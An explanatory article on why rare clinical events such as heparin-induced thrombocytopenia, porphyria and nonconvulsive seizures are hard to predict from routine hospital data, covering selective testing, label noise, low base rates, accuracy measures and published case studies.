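# Why rare clinical events are hard to predict from routine data

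## Events, diagnoses and records: the basic terms

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's data to calculate the probability that the patient has a certain condition now or will develop it within a stated time. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review that counted 363 such models for cardiovascular disease and another that counted 606 for covid-19. Many models use routine data, the information that hospitals and clinics collect on nearly every patient, such as age, vital signs, common blood tests, drugs and past diagnoses.

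Models trained on hospital records have more difficulty predicting rare events that need a special test to confirm, such as a clot in a deep vein, a seizure without convulsions or an immune reaction to a drug. Doctors usually order the test only when they suspect the event, so the records miss some cases, date others late and leave out some kinds of case altogether.

### One patient, three possible records

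Hospitals use a great deal of heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. In up to 1% of patients given heparin, according to the American Society of Hematology, the immune system makes antibodies that activate platelets, the cell fragments that plug wounds. The platelet count drops and clots form despite the heparin. This condition is called heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. About half of untreated patients develop severe clots (Larsen, Nilius and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of Diagnosing Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia*).

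A hypothetical 67-year-old woman has a heart operation and receives heparin from day 1. A reaction to the drug starts on day 6, and by the morning of day 7 her platelet count has fallen by more than half. The hospital records her platelet count and heparin doses whatever happens next, because it does so for every patient.

Suppose a doctor on the ward thinks of the reaction on day 8 and orders an antibody test. It comes back positive that afternoon, the team replaces heparin with another blood thinner, and a specialised laboratory later confirms the finding. Her record gains an order, two results, a new prescription and eventually a billing code. If nobody thinks of the reaction until day 11, when her leg swells with a clot, the same items appear with later dates. A low platelet count has many other causes, so it is also possible that nobody thinks of the reaction at all. In that case she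 goes home on day 12, and the only sign of it in her record is a drop in her platelet count.

The event is the condition itself, present in the patient whether or not anyone has noticed it. Here it is the reaction, which took place in all three versions. The recorded diagnosis is the code, result or prescription in her file from which a later reader would conclude that the event occurred. In the third version she is an undiagnosed case, a patient with the event and no recorded diagnosis. The diagnostic delay is the time from the start of the event to its recorded diagnosis, which is two days in the first version and five in the second.

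Even when doctors suspect the reaction, they can miss some cases. Larsen and colleagues ran the confirming laboratory test on all 1,318 patients in their study, who were all suspected of having the reaction, and found it in 111. Doctors are supposed to start with a clinical score, order an antibody test only for patients with an intermediate or high score, and then confirm positive results. The first two steps would have missed 15 of the 111 cases. Ten patients scored too low to get the antibody test and five tested negative on it, although scoring patients again the next day might have caught a few of these cases.

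A diagnosis can also be missing from the data even though a doctor made it. Swiss hospitals code only diagnoses that used hospital resources, as *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* points out, so a patient's other diseases may not be coded. Records also contain false diagnoses, but *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* concludes that missed cases are the more likely error. Common conditions also go undiagnosed, even when a blood test or an arm cuff is enough to detect them. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, report that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed.

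### From past records to a model

Model builders first decide what the model should predict, for which patients, and what decision it will inform. For rare events, two common purposes are early warning about hospital inpatients and case finding, which means choosing which undiagnosed people to test. In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, for example, a search of 205,571 records for porphyria, an inherited metabolic disorder, led to seven tests and no new cases.

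Model builders must then decide the timing of predictions, which Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) describe with three terms in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*. The prediction time is the moment when someone uses the model. The observation window is the period before that moment from which the model takes its inputs. The prediction window is the period afterward in which the event either occurs or does not. A hospital that wants a new prediction every morning moves all three forward one day at a time, so a single admission becomes several samples.

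Each sample then needs a training label, the yes or no answer that the model learns to reproduce. Builders nearly always take it from the recorded diagnosis, since the event itself isn't in the database. Go back to the woman on heparin, with a prediction at eight each morning and a prediction window of 72 hours:

| Version | Recorded diagnosis | Mornings with the label "yes" | Mornings with the label "no" |
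|---|---|---|---|
| Test on day 8 | Afternoon of day 8 | Days 6, 7 and 8 | Days 1 to 5 |
| Test on day 11 | Afternoon of day 11 | Days 9, 10 and 11 | Days 1 to 8 |
| No test | None | None | Days 1 to 12 |

Three rows of data describe a patient on the morning of day 7, just after her platelet count fell sharply. The inputs are identical in all three, but the label is "yes" in one and "no" in the other two. Computer scientists call errors in labels "label noise", and *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* uses the term for wrong or inconsistent diagnosis codes.

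Once the inputs and labels are ready, a fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The builders then check the model on a test set of patients whose data were not used in fitting, because a model with many adjustable parts that is fitted to few cases can match its training data very well and still fail on new patients.

The inputs must be available to the user at the prediction time, but Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of models for multiple sclerosis in which 44 of 75 relied on inputs that primary care or standard hospitals were unlikely to measure. A less obvious problem is label leakage, in which the inputs reflect the clinicians' own suspicion or treatment of the event. If a doctor stops the woman's heparin on the evening of day 7 because the platelet count looks worrying, the stopped drug is an input on the morning of day 8, and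 a model can use this sign of the doctor's suspicion to predict well on that sample.

Choices about timing greatly change how hard prediction appears. Lauritsen and colleagues divided one set of hospital data into samples in four ways to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ratio of negative to positive samples was 15 to 1 in one version and 750 to 1 in another. The version with the best accuracy figures set its prediction times by counting back from the onset of sepsis, which clinicians don't know in advance. The researchers concluded that a model with excellent figures can have little or no clinical value.

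The score is the finished model's output for a patient, usually a probability between 0 and 1. The hospital picks an alert threshold and flags patients whose scores are at or above it. This choice reflects a judgement about harm, because acting on every risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine false alarms for each real case.

### Measures of accuracy

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors work through the standard measures on a single example. They apply ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women, using a threshold of 10%.

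| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have the event, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event, 414 of 578, or 72%. People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. A doctor looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, because it gives the probability that a flagged woman has cancer, while sensitivity gives the probability that a woman with cancer is flagged.

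The other two measures do not use a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. ADNEX did less well on calibration, because its predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours and there were 434, about 23% more.

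A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly, or the reverse. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but Van Calster and colleagues note that even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

### Who gets the reference test

All 894 of those women came with a known answer, malignant or benign. For many rare events the answer exists only if someone orders the reference test, the special examination that confirms or excludes the event. Four examples:

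- A clot in a deep vein shows on ultrasound, and a clot that has travelled to the lungs (a pulmonary embolism) shows on a CT scan, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. Early detection and prompt treatment of lung clots are critical, according to the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026).
- A nonconvulsive seizure produces no shaking. It takes an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to tell it from the general confusion of a very ill patient.
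- Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia calls for the antibody test, and then for a functional test in which a laboratory mixes the patient's serum with healthy donors' platelets to see whether they clump.
- Acute hepatic porphyria is a group of inherited disorders that cause attacks of severe abdominal pain, with symptoms in roughly 1 person in 100,000. The test is for porphobilinogen in urine, which rises to at least five times the normal limit during an attack. Wang, Bonkovsky and colleagues (2023), in *AGA Clinical Practice Update on Diagnosis and Management of Acute Hepatic Porphyrias*, warn that 15% to 44% of patients with occasional attacks of the commonest type can have normal values between them, so a late test may miss the disease.

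Monitoring every patient with EEG is impractical, mostly because of the labour involved. *Risk Factors for Seizures Among Young Children Monitored With Continuous Electroencephalography* lists the equipment, technicians, network and hours of expert reading that continuous recording requires, and rules out universal monitoring even for children in intensive care who have neurological conditions. Giving everyone the functional test for the heparin reaction is also impractical, because the test is technically difficult and only a few laboratories perform it.

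*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one per 900 scans. The estimated rate for chest scans alone is about the same. At that rate, a hospital that scanned the chests of 100,000 patients for lung clots would cause more than a hundred cancers.

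A false positive can also do harm. In Larsen and colleagues' study, the antibody test was positive in 73 of the 1,207 patients who did not have the heparin reaction. These patients may be given alternative blood thinners, and the researchers put the risk of severe bleeding from those drugs above 40%. *Management of Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia* explains that guidelines generally advise against laboratory testing when the clinical score is low, with exceptions for some patients in intensive care. Testing more people can also find more events without an obvious gain. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports that routine ultrasound consistently finds more vein clots but has not brought a matching fall in lung clots.

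Porphyria is different because a urine sample is cheap and harmless to collect. But the test isn't part of any routine panel, and *A high urinary urobilinogen/serum total bilirubin ratio indicates acute hepatic porphyria* notes that doctors order it only when they think of the disease. All of these reasons lead to selective testing, in which only patients someone chose to test get the reference test, and whether the rest have the disease is unknown.

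### A hospital with 100,000 admissions

In a hypothetical hospital with 100,000 admissions, 500 have a certain event, so the base rate is 0.5%. Of those 500 patients, 200 have a recorded diagnosis and 300 are undiagnosed cases. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a patient with the event gets the test and a recorded diagnosis, is 200 in 500, or 40%. For simplicity, we assume that none of the 99,500 admissions without the event has a false diagnosis on file.

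| | Recorded diagnosis | No recorded diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No event | 0 | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The hospital is invented, but its numbers are plausible. Its base rate of 0.5% fits the "up to 1%" figure for the heparin reaction. Its undiagnosed share of 60% is twice the English figure for diabetes, but well below the share in one group of trauma patients who had weekly ultrasound scans. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* reports that doctors had not suspected 86% of the leg clots those scans found.

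Several problems can prevent useful alerts for those 500 patients. Rarity means that patients without the event greatly outnumber those with it, so even a good model can raise most of its alerts on patients who don't have it. Missing information means that patients with and without the event can look the same in routine data. Selective testing means that some patients are never tested, and the training labels record "no" for them even though the true answer is unknown. Diagnostic delay puts the "yes" label on the wrong day. Flawed scoring checks a model's alerts against the same incomplete diagnoses, so the accuracy figures may also be wrong. Absent case types are groups of patients whose form of the event never led to a recorded diagnosis, so a model has no labelled examples of them to learn from.

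## Rarity: what a low base rate does by itself

Even if every training label were correct, so that the hospital in the running example knew about all 500 events among its 100,000 admissions, rarity would still cause two problems. Most alerts would go to patients who don't have the event, and there would be too few cases to train a model well or to measure how well it performs.

### False alarms

If 500 of 100,000 patients have the event, a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 400 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 patients who don't have the event, which is 4,975 people. Only 400 of the 5,375 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is 7.4%, or about one case for every 13 patients followed up.

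The same model does much better or much worse when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Patients with the event | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 45.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 400 | 4,975 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 40 | 4,998 | 0.8% |

False alerts stay close to 5,000 in every row because nearly all patients are non-cases at all three base rates. True alerts fall tenfold from one row to the next.

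The general rule is simplest in odds, the chance that the event is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An alert multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds rise from 1 to 199 to 16 to 199, a probability of 7.4%, as before. For porphyria, with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same 16-fold increase gives a flagged person a risk of 0.016%, or one case in roughly 6,250 alerts.

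If the model found all 500 cases, its positive predictive value would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Specificity matters far more. For half of the alerts to be right, specificity would have to reach 99.6% at a base rate of 0.5%, and 99.96% at a base rate of 0.05%.

A hospital can also run the model only on a group in which the event is more common, such as patients on heparin if the event is the heparin reaction. This raises the positive predictive value if the model didn't already use the information that defines the group. If it did, patients outside the group already had low scores and set off few alerts.

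Whether a positive predictive value of 7.4% is good enough depends on the reference test. The urine test for porphyria costs around $70, so at 13 tests per case the hospital would spend less than $1,000 to find each one. If the event is a lung clot, the hospital has to do 5,375 CT scans to find 400 clots. At one later cancer per 900 scans, those scans would cause about six cancers. At a base rate of 0.05%, scanning would cause nearly as many cancers but find only 40 clots.

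### Too few cases to learn from or test on

If a model finds 16 of the 20 cases in a test set, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. The model could plausibly be missing almost half of all cases, or only one in 17. If it finds 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. By contrast, 99,500 non-cases are enough to measure specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point. At a base rate of 0.05%, a hospital needs 400,000 admissions to collect 200 test cases, and more to collect cases for training.

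Learning from few cases is unstable for a similar reason. Suppose a record system has 10,000 possible inputs that are unrelated to the disease, each present in 2% of patients. In a group of 30 cases, each input has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in four or more of them by luck. About 30 of the 10,000 inputs will therefore look several times as common in cases as in everyone else. A fitting procedure cannot distinguish these inputs from real signs of disease, and a different set of 30 patients would produce different misleading associations.

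Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, trained several models to detect a rare blood cancer from the records of 67 patients and 110,000 controls. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated the procedure ten times, so each test part held only six or seven cases. XGBoost, a widely used method, had a median sensitivity of 32%, with an interval from 6% to 55%.

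### Why AUROC can look high

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so it does not depend on the number of non-cases. This makes it useful for comparing models across hospitals, but it hides false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.99, which is excellent by the usual standards, the average case ranks above 99% of non-cases. If one person in 100,000 has the disease, about 1,000 people without it still rank above that person. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a model that never raises an alert is right for 99.5% of the admissions in the running example.

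Sycz and colleagues report AUROCs of about 98% for two methods, XGBoost and CatBoost. At the thresholds they used, about 20% of XGBoost's alerts were correct, compared with 3% of CatBoost's. CatBoost had a specificity of 98.4%, so it wrongly flagged 1.6% of 110,000 controls. That is about 1,700 false alerts, compared with about 53 true ones.

Average precision is a better summary for rare events. Patients are ranked from highest score to lowest, and at each true case we calculate the share of patients up to and including that one who are cases. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking gives 100% and a random one gives roughly the base rate, so figures from test sets with different base rates are not directly comparable.

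### Resampling the rare class

Model builders often try to fix the imbalance by copying the cases many times, dropping most of the non-cases, or weighting errors on cases more heavily than errors on non-cases.

Suppose the builders keep all 500 cases and a random 500 of the 99,500 non-cases. Half of the patients in the training data now have the event, so when the model is used in the real hospital, its predicted odds are 199 times too high (99,500 / 500). A patient with a true risk of 0.5% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 7.4% gets 94%. Doctors who relied on these predictions would treat far too many people.

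Balancing the data by copying each of the 500 cases 199 times inflates the predicted odds 199-fold. Model builders can correct this by dividing the odds by 199, but some don't. Either way, the ranking of patients is in principle the same as without resampling, and so are the AUROC and the number of false alarms for any given number of cases found. An alert threshold of 50% on the balanced data is equivalent to one of 0.5% on the original data. Resampling can help a fitting procedure that would otherwise predict "no" for everyone, but the data still contain only 500 distinct cases.

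### Porphyria in Oregon and California

Two connected studies at Oregon Health & Science University followed a rare-disease model through to tests on patients. *Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning* (Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2020) combined the records of 200,000 primary care patients with 5,571 that mentioned porphyria, for a total of 204,413 people after merging duplicates. The billing code for acute intermittent porphyria appeared in 47 records, but chart review confirmed the disease in only 30. The study counted those 30 as cases and everyone else as non-cases.

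The team removed any input that pointed directly to a diagnosis. One was cimetidine, a stomach drug that had a heavy weight in early versions of the model. This was label leakage, because a specialist at the hospital sometimes prescribed the drug for porphyria. The final model had 141 inputs, and the strongest included unexplained abdominal pain, nausea, pain medication and frequent urine tests.

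The researchers tested the model by repeatedly splitting the data in half, training on about 15 cases and testing on about 15 others. The AUROC was 0.775 and the average precision was 6%. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.015%, the share of known cases in the data, so the model's was about 400 times higher. Its true average precision may be somewhat lower, because the team used all 30 cases to choose candidate inputs before splitting the data.

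About 22,000 patients had scores in the same range as the known cases, far too many to review. Cohen and colleagues therefore read the charts of the 100 highest-scoring patients whose records did not mention porphyria. They judged testing likely to be appropriate for four and possibly appropriate for another 18. They called this performance potentially transformative, but nobody yet knew whether any of the 22 had porphyria.

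In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, the team tried to offer these 22 patients a free urine test. Six had died or moved away, and the team could not find a clinician to contact for them. Clinicians for 13 of the other 16 gave permission, and those for the remaining three considered the test inappropriate. Of the 13 patients, four never replied, two dropped out after agreeing, and seven gave a sample, none of whom had porphyria.

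Finding no cases in seven tests is weak evidence against the model. If 6% of such patients had the disease, all seven tests would be negative about 65% of the time (0.94⁷). At the usual 95% level, the result rules out only a true rate above about 35%. At a 6% rate, testing all 22 patients would still have found no cases about a quarter of the time, and the team would have needed 49 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

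The 6% average precision describes how high the known cases rank in the whole database, so it doesn't predict the yield among the people tested. Those 22 patients came from the high scorers without a diagnosis, after a reviewer had removed anyone with another explanation for their symptoms. That review could push the yield above 6%. But the hospital is a referral centre, and its 30 known cases are about 15 times what a population of that size would normally have. The researchers suggest that few undiagnosed cases may have been left to find. If there were none, the yield would be zero however good the model was. The urine test may also have missed someone, since some patients have normal values between attacks.

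*Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data* (Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a California team with more cases. The team built one model to predict who would be referred for porphyria testing and another to predict who would test positive. The second had an F-score (a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 92%. The models identified 406 patients, and the team expected to find 14 new cases if a fifth of them took part. It contacted 372, of whom ten completed the test, and all were negative.

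The forecast of 14 cases, a yield of about 17%, was probably too optimistic. The second model's F-score came from a group in which 72 of 419 people, also 17%, had porphyria. Among all the patients with abdominal pain in the data, only about 7 in 10,000 were known cases. If the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 92% in the group of 419, its false alarm rate was about 1.7%. With the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, its positive predictive value at 7 in 10,000 would be about 4%. The referral model screens patients first, so its actual positive predictive value could be higher. Ten tests would all be negative about 15% of the time at a yield of 17%, and about two-thirds of the time at 4%.

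### Myelofibrosis in Poland

The myelofibrosis study looks more successful. Sycz and colleagues report that their best model found 46% of the known cases, and that doctors who reviewed 150 flagged controls found five with confirmed disease. How they chose and confirmed those patients affects what the result means.

The controls had no myelofibrosis code and no mention of the disease in their records. Every version of the model had flagged 139 of the 150 in more than half of its tests, and the standard version alone had flagged the other 11. Two panels of physicians then read the existing records, and nobody ordered a new test. The original search had missed the five patients' diagnoses because the hospital made them after data collection ended or because the code was missing or wrong. The review therefore confirms that the model can pick out people with the disease, but not that it found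 anyone whom doctors would otherwise have missed.

The 3.3% yield is a minimum, because many of the 150 never had the necessary examinations. According to the study's results table, doctors had ruled out myelofibrosis in 46 of the group of 139, still suspected it in eight and could not tell in 80. The paper's text gives lower counts, which don't add up to 139. The result doesn't conflict with Oregon's, because at a yield of 3.3%, seven tests would all be negative about 79% of the time.

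The study's headline figures also understate the false alarm problem. The researchers drew their 110,000 controls from a larger pool, in which 1,092,913 people had blood counts. In the sample, 14.7% of the best model's alerts were right. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the full pool would produce about ten times as many false alarms and the same number of true ones, so only about 1.7% of alerts would be right. The model might do better on patients at large, who are easier to tell apart from the cases than controls matched by age and sex. Sycz and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits how well the precision figures apply to ordinary practice. Their estimate that a hospital would need under four hours of a doctor's time to review its flagged patients also applies only to the sample.

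### More data, or data from common conditions

Researchers often treat rarity as a shortage of examples that a bigger dataset or knowledge from common conditions could make up for. The best test of whether a bigger dataset helps comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,735,269 ECGs from about 2.1 million patients in Brazil. Cardiologists read every recording and assigned one or more of 66 findings, so a label doesn't depend on whether someone suspected the finding in advance. This makes the dataset a fairly clean test of the effect of rarity alone.

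The model reached an average AUROC of 0.978 across the 66 findings, but an average precision of only 0.561. It did well on some rare findings. For the ECG pattern of one type of severe heart attack, present in 0.4% of the test recordings, its average precision was 0.664. For isorhythmic atrioventricular dissociation, in which the upper and lower chambers of the heart beat independently at similar rates, it was 0.085, and the finding was present in 0.3% of recordings. Because the two findings were about equally common, their base rates in the test set cannot explain the gap.

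More data did help. When Abreu and colleagues trained the same model on a public subset of 15,000 patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.951 and an average precision of 0.410. Trained on the full dataset, with about 140 times as many patients, it reached 0.978 and 0.561. Most of the improvement in AUROC came with the first increases in dataset size, while average precision kept rising as the dataset grew.

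For the rarest findings, though, a bigger dataset adds very few cases. In the preprint of *CODE-II* (2025), by the same team, the training part of the public subset has 12,000 recordings, and 28 of them show isorhythmic dissociation, because the team deliberately included rare findings. The full training set has 2,226,443 recordings, about 185 times as many, but only 35 of them show it.

Rare findings are also more common in the test set than in the full dataset. Isorhythmic dissociation is more than 100 times as common, so an average precision of 0.085 would be much lower in routine use. The researchers had chosen the alert thresholds on data with the usual frequencies, so the thresholds did not suit the test set, and the model missed every case of three rare findings. A different rule, with much lower thresholds, raised overall sensitivity from 80% to 95% but cut the positive predictive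 value from 63% to 23%.

Abreu and colleagues warn against blaming scarcity alone for the low scores, because some findings are subtle or overlap with others, and cardiologists may disagree about them. Abreu and colleagues suggest resampling and reweighting as possible improvements but did not try them, because they wanted a standard training method that others could compare against.

*Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the second idea, borrowing from common conditions, with an intensive care system called KnowRare. The system first trains a neural network on patients of all kinds to predict their next measurements. For each rare condition, it then finds similar conditions by comparing diagnoses, patient measurements and drugs. Finally, it trains the network on the rare condition and the most similar ones together, with an extra step that discourages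 the network from relying on features peculiar to one condition.

Training on all patients clearly beat training only on those with rare conditions. A standard neural network predicting death within 90 days scored 0.339 on a measure close to average precision when trained on the rare patients alone, and 0.725 when trained on everyone. KnowRare scored 0.744, so most of the gain came from using all the data, and the extra 0.019 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. KnowRare had a bigger lead in predicting death in intensive care, scoring 0.709 against 0.636 for the best simpler model, although that model had a slightly higher AUROC.

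These comparisons rest on very few patients. The researchers chose ten conditions from each of two databases, with 10 to 14 patients per condition, and set aside 17% of the patients for testing, or about two per condition. The death rates they list imply about three deaths in the test set for 90-day mortality. A more convincing experiment used septicaemia, a common condition with plenty of test patients. With only 10% of the training data, KnowRare matched or beat a standard network trained on all of it in three of five tasks.

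KnowRare also has an easier task than an early warning system. It predicts outcomes such as death in patients who already have a diagnosis, and patients dying of rare illnesses often have the same failing blood pressure and breathing as patients dying of common ones. To detect a rare condition, a model has to distinguish it from the common conditions that resemble it. The model can learn what the common conditions look like from data on them, but it still needs cases of the rare one to learn how it differs.

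## Missing information: events that only a special test reveals

Even with a correct label for every patient and plenty of cases to learn from, a model can fail if patients with the event have the same routine data as patients without it.

### The best possible score

A model calculates its score from its inputs alone, so patients with identical inputs get identical scores. If 1,000 patients have identical routine data and 30 of them have the event, the best score the model can give them all is 3%. If the alert threshold is 3% or lower, the hospital flags all 1,000 patients and 970 of the alerts are false. If the threshold is higher, it flags nobody and misses all 30 cases. A special test could provide the information missing from the routine data that is needed to separate the 30 from the 970.

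Let p be the share of the group with the event and q the score that everyone in it gets. The average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, about 0.029 here, does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals p, so the best score is 3%. In general, the best score for a patient with inputs x is P(event | x), the probability of the event among all patients with those inputs. Ranking patients by this probability also gives the highest AUROC possible with the same inputs.

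In the hospital with 100,000 admissions and 500 events, suppose the routine data can only divide patients into two groups:

| Group | Patients | Events | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Lower risk | 90,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

The best model flags the higher-risk group, with a sensitivity of 60%, a positive predictive value of 3% and an AUROC of 0.75. Data from another million admissions would help estimate the two risks more precisely but would not improve these figures. The model would also be perfectly calibrated, since 3% of the patients with a score of 3% have the event.

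Only a new input can raise the limit on how well a model can predict these events. If one more blood test split the higher-risk group of 10,000 patients into 2,000 with an 11% risk and 8,000 with a 1% risk, the hospital could flag 2,000 patients and find 220 cases. Without the test, it would have to flag all 10,000 to find 300.

For a real event, nobody knows the limit on how well a model can predict it from a given set of inputs. If a model reaches an AUROC of 0.75, its builders can't tell whether they have used all the information in the inputs or overlooked a pattern. They find out that the limit is higher only when someone builds a better model from the same inputs.

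### Absent, unread and late information

Routine records sometimes lack the information needed to identify an event. For example, *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* notes that clinicians can't tell a nonconvulsive seizure from the general confusion of severe illness without an EEG. If blood tests and vital signs don't distinguish the two either, the best risk estimate for a confused patient is the average risk among confused patients.

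In other cases the information is in the record, but no one has learned to read it. A standard ECG records the heart from 12 angles for ten seconds. At 250 measurements per second from each angle, that is 30,000 numbers. Doctors learn to recognise certain shapes in the tracing, but it may contain other patterns they have never noticed.

Information can also appear only after the event has advanced. The woman on heparin had her reaction on day 6, and her platelet count had fallen sharply by the morning of day 7. On day 3, her record showed only a heart operation and heparin treatment, which she shared with many patients who never react to the drug. A model can flag her reaction on day 7, but on day 3 it can only give her the average risk for such patients. *Frailty Indices and Preoperative Clinical Factors for Predicting Myocardial Injury* found a milder version of this problem in older orthopaedic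 patients. Models using data from before surgery predicted heart injury with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69. Adding data from during and after surgery raised the AUROC to 0.758, but a model that needs those data can't guide preparation for the operation.

A better model can help only if the routine data contain information about the event. If they don't, the hospital has to measure something new, and if the information appears late, the warning will be late too.

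### Detecting an event and predicting one

A model detects an event that is already present at the prediction time and predicts one that has yet to begin. If the event is present, a good enough test could confirm it today, so a score of 3% reflects information missing from the inputs. A future event may depend on things that haven't happened yet, such as heavy bleeding during an operation, and even a complete examination today would leave some uncertainty.

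Training labels often mix new injuries with abnormalities that were already present. Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, used data from before surgery to predict heart injury at a German hospital, with an AUROC of 0.730. They counted a patient as a case if troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, was above the normal limit after the operation. In a letter about the study, *Preoperative troponin and the interpretation of perioperative myocardial injury prediction*, Sarıoğlu (2026) pointed out that some of these patients may already have had high troponin before surgery. High troponin is common in older people and people with kidney disease, and age and kidney function were among the model's strongest predictors.

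The study's figures support this concern. Among patients who had a high-sensitivity troponin test before surgery, the average level was 629 nanograms per litre in those the study counted as cases and 10 in the others. The upper limit of normal was 40. A few extreme values can greatly raise an average, so it is unclear how many patients already had heart damage. In those who did, the model was detecting an existing problem that a blood test before the operation would also have found.

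Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, is harder to detect because it often comes and goes. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Mayo Clinic model that uses ECGs recorded during a normal heart rhythm to identify patients with the condition, with an AUROC of 0.87. Patients were labeled positive if they had a recorded episode before the ECG or within 31 days of it. A patient whose first recorded episode came later might still have had earlier ones that nobody noticed, and only continuous monitoring from the day of the ECG could rule that out.

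### Events without symptoms

Routine data may predict an event that only a special test reveals. To rule this out, we would have to assume that the event has no outward signs and that anything clinicians can't see is also missing from the data.

The best evidence for the first assumption comes from studies that tested patients whether or not they had symptoms. Devereaux, Biccard and colleagues (2017), in *Association of postoperative high-sensitivity troponin levels with myocardial injury and 30-day mortality*, followed 21,842 patients aged 45 or older who had noncardiac surgery. All had troponin tests 6 to 12 hours after the operation and daily for three days. Heart injury occurred in 3,904 patients (17.9%), and 93.1% of these had no symptoms of poor blood supply to the heart.

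After adjustment for other risks, patients with raised troponin but no symptoms or ECG changes died within 30 days at about three times the rate of patients without raised troponin. *Towards routine monitoring for myocardial injury after noncardiac surgery* (Dissanayake, MacDonell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 84% to 93% of these injuries occur without symptoms, and concludes that hospitals will miss most cases unless they test troponin routinely.

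Implanted heart monitors provide similar evidence for atrial fibrillation. Ahluwalia, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Episode‐level and clinical characterization of asymptomatic atrial fibrillation events*, studied 11,267 patients who could press a button on a handheld device when they felt symptoms. The monitors recorded 380,625 episodes, and patients marked only 1.6% of them. About 84% of patients never marked one. The true share of silent episodes is probably somewhat lower than the 98.4% left unmarked, because people forget to press the button or are asleep. These patients had monitors for medical reasons, so they may differ from the general population.

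A randomised trial avoids that last problem. *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* describes the LOOP trial, which invited a random sample of people aged 70 or older with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure but no known atrial fibrillation, and assigned some to an implanted monitor and the rest to usual care. The monitored group had three times as many diagnoses, which suggests that usual care missed about two-thirds of the cases a monitor would have found. The extra diagnoses did not significantly reduce strokes.

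Some of the extra cases may be very mild. According to *Atrial Fibrillation Burden Detected by Dual-Chamber Pacemakers*, pacemakers recorded atrial fibrillation in 105 of 152 patients with no history of it, but in 66 of those 105 the episodes lasted six minutes or less. Whether an event is rare or common can therefore depend on how long an episode must last for researchers to count it.

The evidence for seizures is weaker, because doctors chose which patients to monitor. *An Insight into the Current Understanding of Status Epilepticus* describes a study of 550 children under continuous EEG in 11 hospitals in the United States and Canada. About 30% of them had seizures, and in a third of those children the seizures showed only on the EEG. *Neurocritical care update* reports nonconvulsive seizures in 18% to 34% of monitored patients in neurological intensive care. Neither figure applies to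 intensive care patients in general.

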